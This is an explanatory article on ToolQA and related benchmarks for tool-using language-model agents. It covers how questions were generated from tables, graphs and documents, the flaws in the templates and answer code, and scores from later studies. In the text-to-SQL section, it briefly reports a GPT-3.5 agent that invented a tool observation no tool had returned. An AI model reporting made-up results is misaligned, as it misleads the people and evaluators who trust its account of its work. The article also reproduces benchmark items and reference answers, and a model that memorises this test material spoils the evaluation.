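# ToolQA and later benchmarks for question answering with tools: what they test over tables, graphs and documents

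## What is a tool-augmented question answering benchmark?

A tool-augmented question answering benchmark tests whether a language model can find answers by using software. Each item consists of a question, a data source containing the answer, and tools for searching or calculating. The model must choose tools, use them in a workable order and return an answer, which a program compares with the correct one. ToolQA, which five researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology released in June 2023, is an early example. Its questions cover topics such as the delay of a particular flight or the price of coffee on a given day.

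### What a model has to look up

A language model learns from a very large body of text and can then answer many questions without help, but its knowledge has gaps. Training stops on some date, so the model has no record of later events, and *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that what it does know quickly goes out of date. A model also often fails to learn facts that appear in few documents. It can usually name the capital of Peru, for example, but not the number of reviews that one café in Arizona has received. Private records, such as a person's calendar, should not be in the training text at all.

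When a user asks about any of these, a model may still give a fluent and specific answer that is false, an error researchers call hallucination. Models in 2023 also made many arithmetic mistakes. In *ToolQA*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave both problems as reasons for connecting models to outside tools. A database can supply the fact and a calculator can do the arithmetic, if the model uses them properly.

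### The agent loop

A tool is a program, such as a search engine or a calculator, that the model can call by writing a request for it. The model produces only text, so it depends on the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, picks out the model's requests, runs them, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.

Each such request is a tool call. It consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool should work with. In `GetValue[DepDelay]`, the name is GetValue and the only argument is DepDelay, a column in a table of flights. The tool's output is the observation. An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads observations in this loop until it gives a final answer. The full record of one attempt, from the question to the answer, is a trajectory.

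*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop the form that ToolQA's strongest early agents used. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Before a call, the model writes a short "thought" about what it has found so far and what it needs next. At step t, the agent chooses its next action based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation o and action a up to that point. An agent without thoughts chooses from a set A of tool calls. ReAct expands this set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language, so writing a thought also counts as an action. A thought âₜ changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), which the model reads when it chooses its next step.

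Thoughts helped, but only slightly on questions of fact. On one set of Wikipedia questions, Yao and colleagues found that PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without them. Researchers dispute why thoughts help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on sequential tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, the gains came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. This is relevant to ToolQA because Zhuang and colleagues put eight worked examples before every question they gave to a ReAct agent.

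Another weakness of the loop is that it follows a single path. Yao and colleagues saw agents keep repeating the same thought and the same call. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) found the same problem and let the model abandon a failing series of calls and go back to try another. The basic cycle of thought, tool call and observation has nonetheless lasted, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still describes it.

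### Tables, graphs and document collections

A question's reference corpus is the store of data that holds its answer. In ToolQA, a reference corpus takes one of three forms, and the prompt Zhuang and colleagues wrote for their agents includes a worked example for each.

"What was the trading volume of coffee on 2000-01-14?" is a table question that one database query can answer. The query selects the Volume column from the row with that date, and the observation is 10115. The agent needs to know which columns the table has and how its dates are formatted. A database's schema describes its tables, columns and data types.

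A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. ToolQA's graphs come from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science. In one of them, the nodes are authors and a link joins two people who have written a paper together. To answer "How many collaborators does Chao Zhang have in the DBLP graph?", the agent loads the graph and calls a tool that lists the neighbours of a node. In this example, the tool returns six names, and the model counts them itself and answers 6.

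A document collection is plain prose. To answer "Where did Stephen's Opera performance take place?", the agent sends a few words to a retriever, a tool that returns the passages most similar to a query. The relevant passage describes an evening at the Lyric Opera House on 29 January 2022, and the model has to find the place in the text. Because there is no column to filter on, the agent can do little except try another query if the retriever returns the wrong passage.

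ToolQA has thirteen tools. Four work on tables, including one that runs SQL database queries, four work on graphs, and two work on documents. The other three are a calculator, a Python interpreter, and Finish, which submits the answer and ends the loop.

### One trajectory from start to finish

In the first worked example in the prompt, the question is how many extra minutes Delta flight DL1575 took from Atlanta (ATL) to Orlando (MCO) on 12 January 2022. Zhuang and colleagues supplied this trajectory as a model for agents to follow, so it shows the loop working as intended.

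| Step | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `LoadDB[flights]` | The table is ready; a list of its columns |
| 2 | `FilterDB`, with four conditions as its arguments: the ticket-selling airline's flight number is 1575, the date is 12 January 2022, the plane leaves from ATL and it lands at MCO | One row left |
| 3 | `GetValue[DepDelay]` | -7.0 |
| 4 | `GetValue[ArrDelay]` | -17.0 |
| 5 | `Calculate[(-17)-(-7)]` | -10 |
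| 6 | `Finish[-10]` | |

The agent writes a thought before each call. In its first thought, it identifies the question as one about flights, which matters because it could have opened the coffee prices or the personal agenda instead. The first call returns an observation that lists about sixty column names, several of which are easy to confuse. For example, the table has one flight number for the airline that sells the ticket and another for the airline that operates the plane.

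The second call filters a table of about four million rows down to one. Its conditions omit the airline code DL, so another airline's flight 1575 on the same route and day could also have matched, but the observation shows that only one row did.

The next two observations are negative because the plane left seven minutes early and landed seventeen minutes early. The extra time in transit is the arrival delay minus the departure delay, (-17) - (-7) = -10, so the flight took ten minutes less than planned. The arithmetic is easy, but an agent that subtracted in the wrong order would answer 10, and one that took "extra minutes" to mean lateness on arrival would answer -17.

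The answer could also come from the table's columns for the scheduled and actual duration of each flight. The difference between them should be the same -10, and a single SQL query could fetch both columns.

The example also shows why a model needs observations. Zhuang and colleagues tested a second method, Chameleon, in which the model writes out the whole list of calls before any of them runs. Their prompt for Chameleon contains the same flight question and the same six calls. The fifth call is `Calculate[(-17)-(-7)]`, but a model that plans in advance cannot know either number. Zhuang and colleagues attribute Chameleon's poor results to this inability to use feedback, and report that its plans often contained impossible actions or left out arguments.

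### What ToolQA is and why it appeared

Zhuang and colleagues define an item of the benchmark as a question, an answer, the reference corpora and the available tools. For a question like the one about DL1575, these would be the question, the reference answer -10 (the answer that the benchmark counts as correct), the flights table and the thirteen tools. The released files record only an identifier, a question and an answer for each item. The items share the corpora and tools, so an item doesn't show the agent where to look. The tools are not compulsory, and the researchers use the *ToolQA* code repository to invite others to replace them with better ones, such as a stronger retriever.

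Zhuang and colleagues built ToolQA because of a flaw in how researchers had been testing tools. Before 2023, researchers mostly gave a model a search engine or a calculator and checked whether its score on an existing set of questions went up. But a model might answer many of those questions from memory. Zhuang and colleagues give the example "What team did Kobe Bryant start his NBA career with?" A model answers "Los Angeles Lakers" with or without a search tool, so the answer doesn't show whether the tool helped.

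*ReAct* reports an example on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. PaLM-540B scored 29.4% when it reasoned step by step with no tools, and 27.4% as a ReAct agent with access to Wikipedia. The first figure is its no-tool accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right by memory, reasoning or guessing. Someone who saw only the 27.4% might credit the searching, although the same model did slightly better without it.

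The Wikipedia tool was of some use, even though Yao and colleagues had made it weak on purpose to force the model to reason about what to look up. On a second test, where the model had to check claims against Wikipedia, the agent beat step-by-step reasoning by 60.9% to 56.3%. But a score on HotpotQA mixes memory with tool use, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

ToolQA uses data that the models of 2023 were unlikely to have memorised, across eight domains that include recent flights, local businesses and an invented personal agenda. ChatGPT without tools still got 5.6% of the easier questions right, so Zhuang and colleagues slightly overstate the case in saying that every question can be answered only with tools. But the gap between answering from memory and looking answers up is far wider than on HotpotQA.

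Yuchen Zhuang, Yue Yu, Kuan Wang, Haotian Sun and Chao Zhang posted the ToolQA paper as a preprint in June 2023. It then appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. Researchers on tool use still cite it, for example in *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026).

### API-Bank and the two ToolBenches

Other groups published tests of tool use in the same few months as ToolQA. Zhuang and colleagues write that API-Bank and ToolBench mainly compared a model's calls with a fixed correct sequence, whereas ToolQA checks only the answer. Their description of the other two benchmarks fits API-Bank loosely and ToolBench poorly.

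For API-Bank, released in April 2023, Li and colleagues built 73 APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) for everyday purposes such as weather forecasts. Human annotators wrote 314 dialogues containing 753 API calls. A model's call counts as correct if it makes the same queries or changes to the database as the annotator's call and returns the same result, even if the wording differs.

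Two separate benchmarks are called ToolBench. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first in May, with eight tasks that range from editing Google Sheets to controlling robots. A typical instruction is to change the price of beef in a spreadsheet to 10, and the correct call writes 10 into cell C2. Each test case comes with a correct set of calls, but for most tasks the evaluation runs the model's calls and checks the outcome, so a different sequence can pass.

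The second and larger ToolBench is part of *ToolLLM*, which came out in July 2023, after the ToolQA preprint. It covers 16,464 real APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. Qin and colleagues did not set one correct sequence of API calls for each instruction, because the APIs change over time and any instruction has countless valid solutions. ChatGPT judges whether an attempt succeeded, and it agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time.

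ToolQA is distinguished by its kind of task. Its questions have short answers that a program can compute from the data, so grading requires neither an annotator's tool calls for comparison nor a second model as judge. An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer after some clean-up of format. For the DL1575 question, the agent must answer -10, but it can reach that answer by any route.

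## How were ToolQA's questions and answers made?

To build ToolQA, Zhuang and colleagues first collected data, then wrote question templates with ChatGPT's help, and finally wrote programs to fill in the templates and compute the answers. A template is a question with empty slots, such as "What was the highest coffee price on {DATE}?" People chose the templates, and the programs produced all but 100 of the 1,530 questions.

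### Collecting the data

The researchers had three requirements for a reference corpus. Ideally, it should not overlap with language models' training data. Its facts should depend on a context, such as a date or a person, so that a model cannot work them out from general knowledge. It should contain everything a model needs to answer the questions.

ToolQA draws its facts from six contexts. For the temporal context, it uses records of US flights in 2022 and daily coffee prices from 2000 to 2022. The spatial data are Yelp's records of businesses in eight metropolitan areas of the United States and Canada, and Airbnb listings in New York. The social context has two graphs built from DBLP records dated after 2020, one of authors and one of papers. The scientific context uses SciREX, a collection of 438 machine learning papers, because GPT models easily invent the scores a method achieved on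 a dataset. The mathematical questions come from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school word problems. The personal context is an agenda that ChatGPT invented.

Only the agenda data is certain to meet the first requirement, because it was created for the benchmark. The other data was already on public websites. For Yelp, Airbnb and much of the coffee data, the researchers relied on the facts being too detailed for a model to remember.

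### The invented agenda

A real calendar would have raised privacy problems, so the researchers made one up. They had ChatGPT list 100 English first names and then generate events in batches of 100, each with a start time, an end time and a place, aiming for 10,000 events. A program assigned each event a random name from the list and a random day in 2022. This produced 9,494 distinct entries, and ChatGPT rewrote each one as a short prose passage, like the one about Stephen's opera performance.

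The random draws make guessing very hard, because one of Grace's entries doesn't help a model predict another. She has no job, habits or friends to connect them. The random draws also make the agenda unlike a real one, which would have weekly meetings and appointments that move. The 9,494 entries average about 26 a day over the year. The first eight hard agenda questions are all about the number of events on some date, and their answers range from 20 to 38.

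### Writing the templates

Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT propose question templates and selected among them by hand. They chose this method over relying only on human experts, who write good questions but slowly, or only on a language model, which writes some questions that the data cannot answer and others that are too easy.

They showed ChatGPT some of the data and told it to write "diverse and challenging" template questions. It produced around 50 for each source, which would make about 350 for the seven sources that use templates. The researchers then went through them all and applied two rules:

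- They dropped a template if ChatGPT could answer more than 50% of its questions without tools. "What is the distance between LAX and SFO?" fails this rule, because the distance between two airports never changes and a model can memorise it.
- They dropped a template if the data did not contain the answer. "What is the average price from LAX to SFO?" fails because the flights table has no prices.

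From the remaining templates, they chose the 117 that they considered most representative and diverse, about a third of the candidates. The 50% limit is generous, given that the aim was to exclude questions a model can answer from memory. It would keep a template whose questions ChatGPT answers correctly 40% of the time.

Zhuang and colleagues described this step more loosely in the first version of their paper, from June 2023. It doesn't include the 50% rule or the figure of 117, and its sample prompt also included an instruction for ChatGPT to supply the answers. In both versions, however, the benchmark's answers come from programs.

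### From slot to answer

Zhuang and colleagues illustrate the remaining steps with a template that asks whether the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} was cancelled or diverted. A program fills the slots with values from the flights table, so the question becomes whether the flight from LAX (Los Angeles) to MDW (Chicago Midway) on 01/09/22 was cancelled or diverted.

To answer the question, the researchers wrote a Python function, called an operator, for each tool needed. They joined these operators into a tool chain, a sequence that is fixed for the template. The chain loads the table, keeps the rows that match the question's origin, destination and date, and reads whether the flight was cancelled or diverted. The same chain can answer every other question from the template when given that question's values.

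The program has an easier task than the agent because it starts with the three values and the column each belongs to. The agent is given only the sentence, so it must recognise LAX and MDW as airport codes, read 01/09/22 as 9 January and not 1 September, and rewrite the date in the table's format.

The example is also ambiguous in a way the program cannot detect. An airline may fly the same route several times a day, so "the flight from LAX to MDW" may match several rows, and perhaps only one of those flights was cancelled. The final list of templates does not include this one, and the most similar one on the list also gives the airline and flight number, which removes most of the ambiguity.

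Computing the answers is more reliable than having people or a model write them, because nobody has to average hundreds of coffee prices by hand and a chain of several steps is no more prone to slips than a single lookup. But an answer is right only if the program does what the question says. The paper's appendix prints the code for the hard template "What percentage of the flights from {ORIGIN} were delayed on {FLIGHTDATE}?", and that code counts cancelled flights rather than delayed ones. If an airport had 200 departures scheduled in a day, of which 50 left late and 4 were cancelled, the right answer would be 25%, but the program would return 2.0%. If the released answers came from this code, an agent that worked out the correct percentage would be marked wrong.

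### Easy and hard questions

An easy question mainly involves finding a single piece of information. A hard question requires combining or comparing several, for example by taking an average. "What was the daily coffee price closing on {DATE}?" is easy, and "What was the average coffee price from {START-DATE} to {END-DATE}?" is hard. The table shows the number of ToolQA questions of each kind, with the number of templates in brackets.

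| Domain | Context | Kind of data | Size | Easy questions (templates) | Hard questions (templates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Temporal | Table | 4,078,318 rows | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| Coffee | Temporal | Table | 5,746 rows | 100 (8) | 130 (13) |
| Yelp | Spatial | Table | 150,346 rows | 100 (11) | 100 (10) |
| Airbnb | Spatial | Table | 102,599 rows | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| GSM8K | Mathematical | None | None | 100 (none) | None |
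| DBLP | Social | Graph | 553,320 (no unit given) | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| SciREX | Scientific | Documents | 438 papers | 100 (1) | 100 (4) |
| Agenda | Personal | Documents | 10,000 entries | 100 (5) | 100 (5) |
| Total | | | | 800 (55) | 730 (62) |

The easy and hard levels only roughly match the length of the tool chain, which is how Zhuang and colleagues explain them in the code repository. The question about Delta flight DL1575 comes from an easy template, and its worked solution takes six calls. "What was the highest coffee price from {START-DATE} to {END-DATE}?" is a hard template, but an agent can solve it with one SQL query and a call to Finish, or in five calls with the simpler database tools. Some easy templates also require more than finding one fact. To find the venue where two authors collaborated most, an agent has to count their joint papers at each venue.

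### Choosing questions that ChatGPT had failed

Unlike ToolQA's other questions, the 100 from GSM8K have no template or reference corpus, and the agent can use only a calculator or a Python interpreter. Zhuang and colleagues ran ChatGPT on GSM8K without tools and chose the 100 from the questions it got wrong. When they later tested ChatGPT on those 100, it got 26% right.

This is expected when problems are selected because a model failed them once. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If it solves each of 100 problems half the time, it will fail about 50 on the first run and solve about 25 of those 50 on a second run, although neither the model nor the problems have changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

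More generally, let p be the chance that ChatGPT solves a given problem on one attempt. The problem enters the failed set with probability 1 − p, so the expected score on a second attempt is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p],

where E is the average over all the problems. If ChatGPT always gave the same answer to a problem, every p would be 0 or 1 and the second score would be 0%. If all problems were equally hard for it, the second score would equal its ordinary average.

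Zhuang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Advancing Reasoning and Planning in Large Language Models via Reward Shaping*, gives that average as 67.3% for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in these tests. The 26% falls between the two extremes. At these rates, the model would fail about 33 of every 100 GSM8K problems on the first attempt and solve 8 or 9 of those on the second. This is an estimate, because the 67.3% came from a prompt with four worked examples, and a change of prompt or model version between the two runs could also have turned some failures into successes.

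The selected problems are still harder than average. Zhuang reports that GPT-4 scored 86.6% on GSM8K as a whole and 66.0% on the 100 questions selected for ToolQA. The researchers did not choose the questions based on GPT-4's failures, so chance errors by GPT-4 cannot explain the drop.

But choosing questions that ChatGPT got wrong makes the set unfair to ChatGPT. A model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would tend to score higher. The selection also favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

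The baseline for a new method on these questions is 26%, not 0%, because a tool that did nothing would appear to correct about a quarter of ChatGPT's failures. With GPT-3.5, Zhuang and colleagues measured 27% for Chameleon and 23% for ReAct. The standard error of a 26% score on 100 questions is about 4.4 percentage points, so neither result shows that the tools helped or hurt. Keeping only questions that ChatGPT failed several times would have reduced the problem. If ChatGPT solves a question half the time, it has a 1 in 2 chance of failing it once but only a 1 in 32 chance of failing it five times in a row.

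### What templates save and what they cost

The main strength of templates is that they save work. Zhuang and colleagues produced 1,430 questions with answers from 117 templates, each with its own chain. They also published the code that generates the questions, so anyone can make more by changing only the file paths. If the released questions leak into a model's training data, a tester can generate new ones with other dates, flights and businesses.

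The fresh questions would still come from the same 117 templates. The researchers offer the generator for training models as well as testing them, and a model trained on its output will have practised every kind of question in the benchmark. New values make it harder to rely on memorised answers, but such a model could still have memorised the steps for answering each kind of question.

Templates also make the benchmark smaller than it looks. An agent that knows which column holds the taxi time will probably get most questions about taxi times right, and an agent that picks the wrong column will get most of them wrong. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for such clusters. If n questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group, the questions carry as much information as

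n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take the 100 hard flight questions, with ten questions for each of ten templates. If ρ is 0, they count as 100 questions. At 0.5 they count as about 18, and at 1 as ten. Zhuang and colleagues give scores by domain and not by template, so the true value of ρ is unknown. The extreme case is SciREX, where all 100 easy questions come from one template. A score there measures one skill, which is finding the result that a named method achieved on a named dataset.

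In *From Failure to Mastery*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about agent training data. They write that random sampling and shallow generation often produce simple, similar examples that lack complex, implicit dependencies between steps. ToolQA's hard templates do require several steps, but questions from the same template require the same steps and differ only in their values.

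The wording is another drawback. Real users rarely write "the CRS-recorded arrival time" to mean the scheduled arrival (CRS refers to an airline's reservation system). Many templates also name the source of the answer. All five hard agenda templates contain the words "agenda table", and nine of the ten hard DBLP templates mention the DBLP citation network. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which source to use, as it would if a person simply asked when a colleague was free.

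### Mistakes in the published templates

In the paper's list of templates, eight of the ten easy flight templates have {ORIGIN} where the date should be, as in "Was the flight {CARRIER}{NUMBER} from {ORIGIN} to {DEST} cancelled on {ORIGIN}?" The question about DL1575 has a real date there, so the error is probably in the list and not in the questions.

Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. Zhuang and colleagues count thirteen hard coffee templates but list eleven. The list probably omits two, since the 130 hard coffee questions would divide evenly into thirteen groups of ten. For SciREX, they count four hard templates but list five, one of which repeats the only easy SciREX template word for word. Without that one, the list matches the count. They give the agenda 10,000 entries in the table of domains but 9,494 in the description of how they made the agenda.

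An easy Yelp template for questions about a business's postal code mistakenly includes that postal code to identify the business. If the released questions follow the printed wording, a model can copy the answer from the question without opening the Yelp table, which could affect scores.

The same counts of thirteen coffee templates, four SciREX templates and 10,000 agenda entries appear uncorrected in the repository and in Zhuang's 2025 dissertation. As of May 2026, the repository's last recorded change was on 19 August 2023.

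## What do questions over tables test?

More than half of ToolQA's questions (830 of 1,530) are about four tables: US flights, coffee prices, Yelp businesses and Airbnb listings. The largest table, US flights, holds roughly 245 million values. No model can read that much, so an agent has to describe the rows it wants and let a program find them.

The coffee table, with 5,746 rows, is now small enough for some models to read whole. At a guess of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) a row, it comes to about 230,000 tokens, and the largest models accept a million or more. They would still have to do the arithmetic, but the table's size no longer forces them to use a tool.

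### What the table tools can do

An agent has three simple tools for opening a table and picking things out of it, and two that run code.

| Tool | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| LoadDB | Opens one of the four tables and lists its columns | Show any rows, so the agent does not see how the table writes a date or an airline's name |
| FilterDB | Keeps the rows that meet conditions such as `Origin=ATL`, and reports how many are left | Sort, group or average rows, or compare one column with another |
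| GetValue | Lists the values of one column in the remaining rows | Summarise them; a long list can exceed the amount of text the model accepts |
| SQLInterpreter | Runs a database query, which can count, average and sort | Make up for an agent that does not know the names of the table and its columns |
| PythonInterpreter | Runs a program that the model writes | Supply the data; in the one worked example, the model types the numbers into the program itself |

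Zhuang and colleagues say the two code tools can take in data from the other tools, but none of their eight worked examples shows an agent doing this. The only SQL query in those examples reads from a table called `coffee.coffee_data`. LoadDB doesn't give that name, so to query the flights data, an agent has to guess that the flights table's name follows the same pattern or query the database for its list of tables.

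FilterDB reports the number of rows left after filtering, so the agent can use it to count. Four of the ten hard flight templates ask only for a count, such as the number of flights diverted on a date, and one filter answers each of them. To compute an average, the agent can list the values with GetValue and paste them into the calculator, which works for twenty values but not for several thousand.

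### Easy questions: finding the right cell

Most easy questions ask for one value in one row, and the difficulty is in matching the question's wording to the table's columns. If a question mentions flight DL1575, for example, no column of the flights table contains "DL1575". The agent has to know that DL is the code for Delta, look for it in the column of airline codes, and look for 1575 in a separate column of flight numbers. If the question gives the airline's full name instead, the agent needs a third column.

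Some coffee questions are about whether a day was "bearish or bullish". The table has no such column, so the agent has to know that the price closes higher than it opened on a bullish day. For Yelp, the hard part is identifying the right business, because a template such as "What state is {NAME} located in?" may be filled with the name of a chain that has branches in several states. Airbnb questions come closest to pure lookup, because nine of the ten easy templates give the listing's ID number.

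*Memento No More* (2025) measures how much of this skill carries over from one table to another. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on ToolQA questions about two of the four tables and tested it on the other two. They compared it with the same model given written hints about the tools but no ToolQA training. Training on other tables raised the score on Airbnb from 50.3% to 76.7%, changed the scores on Yelp and coffee by about two points or less, and lowered the score on flights from 49.4% to 46.1%.

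So some of the skill is general, such as loading a table, filtering it and reading off a value. On Airbnb, the model had apparently been missing mostly these general skills. Questions about flights also require knowledge of that particular table. *Memento No More* suggests that training on the other tables doesn't teach a model to read flight identifiers or work out delays. A model can learn to do both, since training that included flight questions brought the score to 98.3%.

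### Hard questions: working on many rows

Hard questions ask for averages, extremes, changes over time and distances. Five of the twenty hard Yelp and Airbnb templates involve distance. One asks how many reviews businesses have on average if they lie within five miles of a named business. The agent has to find the coordinates of the named business, compute the distance from there to every other business, keep those within five miles and average their review counts. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, the distance is

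d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ),

where R is the radius of the earth, about 3,959 miles. FilterDB can't apply this formula, because it only compares a column with a fixed value. The best it can do is to keep a square, using an upper and a lower limit for each coordinate. A circle fills π/4, or about 79%, of the square around it, so if businesses were spread evenly, about one in five of the remaining rows would be too far away. SQL can compute the formula for every row.

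Categories cause a different problem because a Yelp business can belong to several, and Yelp's public file stores them as one piece of text. A filter for rows whose category equals "Bakeries" would miss a business listed under "Bakeries, Coffee & Tea, Food", so the agent needs a query that searches inside the text.

Agents still confuse looking up one value with summarising many. *CompSkill* (2026) ran ToolQA's own ReAct agent on newer models and gave it short guides to the databases. Shen, Zhu and colleagues note that a guide to looking up single entries does not explain how to answer a question that needs a total or an average. In one test, the agent received the right guide and a second one. It solved 8 fewer of 96 tasks when the second guide covered another kind of question on the same database than when it covered a different database. A guide to the right database but the wrong procedure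 looks as if it applies, so it is harder to ignore. Even with a well-chosen guide, the agent solved only 256 of 332 ToolQA tasks with GPT-5.6-luna.

### What percentage of flights were delayed?

One hard template is "What percentage of the flights from {ORIGIN} were delayed on {FLIGHTDATE}?" Suppose the question is about Raleigh-Durham (RDU) on 12 January 2022, and the table lists 200 flights from the airport that day (all numbers here are invented). Sixty left late, 30 of them by fifteen minutes or more, and the airlines cancelled 4 others.

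With the simple tools, an agent can get an answer in five calls:

| Step | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `LoadDB[flights]` | A list of columns |
| 2 | `FilterDB[Origin=RDU, FlightDate=2022-01-12]` | 200 rows |
| 3 | `FilterDB[Origin=RDU, FlightDate=2022-01-12, DepDelay>0]` | 60 rows |
| 4 | `Calculate[60/200*100]` | 30 |
| 5 | `Finish[30.0%]` | |

With SQL, one query does the work of the first four:

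```sql
SELECT 100 * SUM(DepDelay > 0) / COUNT(*)
FROM flights.flights_data
WHERE Origin = 'RDU' AND FlightDate = '2022-01-12';
```

The query counts the flights whose departure delay is above zero, divides by the number of flights and multiplies by 100. It also gives 30%.

But both routes take "delayed" to mean late by any amount. The table's `DepDel15` column instead marks departures at least fifteen minutes late, the threshold that the US Department of Transportation uses in its punctuality statistics. By that definition, 30 of the 200 flights were delayed and the answer is 15%. Both readings are valid. An analyst would ask which one the person meant or report both, but a ToolQA agent cannot ask, and only one answer counts as correct.

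The agent could also measure lateness on arrival instead of departure, and it could leave the four cancelled flights out of the total, since they never left. With 196 flights, the two percentages become 30.6% and 15.3%. An agent could exclude the cancelled flights without noticing. If the database leaves their delays blank, a query that uses `100 * AVG(DepDelay > 0)` skips those rows and returns 30.6%, although it looks equivalent to the one above. Combining the two definitions of late, two points of measurement and two totals gives eight possible answers.

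The code that Zhuang and colleagues print for this template uses none of them and counts cancelled flights instead. It creates a question only if the airport had at least one cancellation that day. That check makes sense for a question about cancellations, so the mistake may be in the question's wording rather than the code.

The template that asks for an airport's average delay has a similar problem. Early departures are negative numbers in the `DepDelay` column and zeros in `DepDelayMinutes`. For three flights that left 7 minutes early, on time and 37 minutes late, the average is 10 minutes by the first column and about 12.3 by the second.

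### How this differs from text-to-SQL

Researchers were testing models on databases well before ToolQA, using text-to-SQL tests, in which the model turns a question into a database query. The best known are Spider (2018), BIRD (2023) and Spider 2.0, which uses large company databases. In the basic form, the model receives a question and the schema of one database and writes one query. To measure execution accuracy, the grader runs this query and a reference query and compares the results, so, as in ToolQA, a model can pass with a query very different from the reference.

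BIRD also includes notes that clarify what some terms and values mean. In its toxicology database, for example, a note defines the label "+" as marking a molecule as carcinogenic (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026, *CLAIMDB*). ToolQA's questions have no such notes, but a BIRD version of the delayed-flights question could include one defining "delayed" as `DepDel15 = 1`, which would remove the ambiguity.

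In other respects, ToolQA's table questions are simpler than text-to-SQL tests. Each domain has a single table, so an agent never has to join tables, which is a large part of the difficulty in Spider and BIRD. It also doesn't have to combine several databases, as in the later Data Agent Benchmark.

ToolQA also requires the agent to choose the database, discover its columns and react when a call fails. Early agents often chose the wrong database. Zhuang and colleagues found that, for questions about all four tables, models tended to search the personal agenda instead, perhaps because it also contains dates. On hard coffee questions, one GPT-3.5 agent switched to SQL after its filters had failed repeatedly, although none of the worked examples had shown it how to do so. In another attempt, the same kind of agent made up an observation that no tool had returned. Switching to code also brought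 new mistakes, and GPT-3.5 made nearly ten times as many errors with the SQL and Python tools on hard questions as on easy ones.

The two kinds of test have since become harder to tell apart, because many of the systems on BIRD's leaderboard are now agents. Their scores are hard to interpret because some of the reference queries are wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audits BIRD and Spider 2.0 and re-scores 16 BIRD agents on corrected questions. ClaimDB, which Theologitis and colleagues built from BIRD's databases, shows in more detail what goes wrong when a model queries a database on its own.

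### ClaimDB: checking claims against large databases

In ClaimDB, the agent receives a claim instead of a question and has to decide whether a database supports it, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information to settle it. The benchmark has 53,368 claims about 80 databases. The average claim comes with 11.3 tables and 4.6 million rows, which would be about 110 million tokens as text. Larger databases have more claims, which partly explains the high average, and some of the smaller databases might fit into a model's context.

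Theologitis and colleagues started from BIRD's roughly 11,000 pairs of questions and queries. They kept a pair only if the query sorts or aggregates rows, compares them across groups, or joins three or more tables, and if its result has at most ten rows. This left about 6,500 pairs. They ran each query to get the true answer, and GPT-5 wrote claims that agree with it, conflict with it or go beyond the data. Three smaller models from other companies then checked each claim, and it was discarded if any of them rejected it, which removed about 14% of the claims.

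One of the original questions asks which five California cities have the lowest school enrolment. A supported claim lists the right five cities, and a contradicted claim names others. For the third label, GPT-5 wrote three kinds of claims. Some are about things the database does not record, such as how many families in one of the cities choose homeschooling. Others are opinions, such as which city has the "most nurturing" schools. The rest are speculation about what would have happened if a city had opened a new school.

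The agent has one tool, which runs any SQL query on the right database. The agent fails if it makes more than 20 calls. Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three labels, so guessing scores about 33%. The table shows nine of the models and the share of each kind of claim they labelled correctly.

| Model | All claims | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
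|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 68.5% | 82.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.7% | 74.2% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | 57.7% | 65.6% | 10.7% |
| Cogito 14B | 43.5% | 14.1% | 18.4% | 97.3% |
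| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% | 22.2% | 7.9% | 72.6% |

Seventeen of the 30 models scored below 55%. All 30 are small or low-cost models from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The tool was necessary, since GPT-5-mini scored 36.7% without it, which is close to guessing.

The two best models usually wrote queries that ran and returned results, 93% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The failed queries were spread evenly between claims the models got right and claims they got wrong, so writing valid SQL was not the main obstacle. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the errors come from how the models compose their queries.

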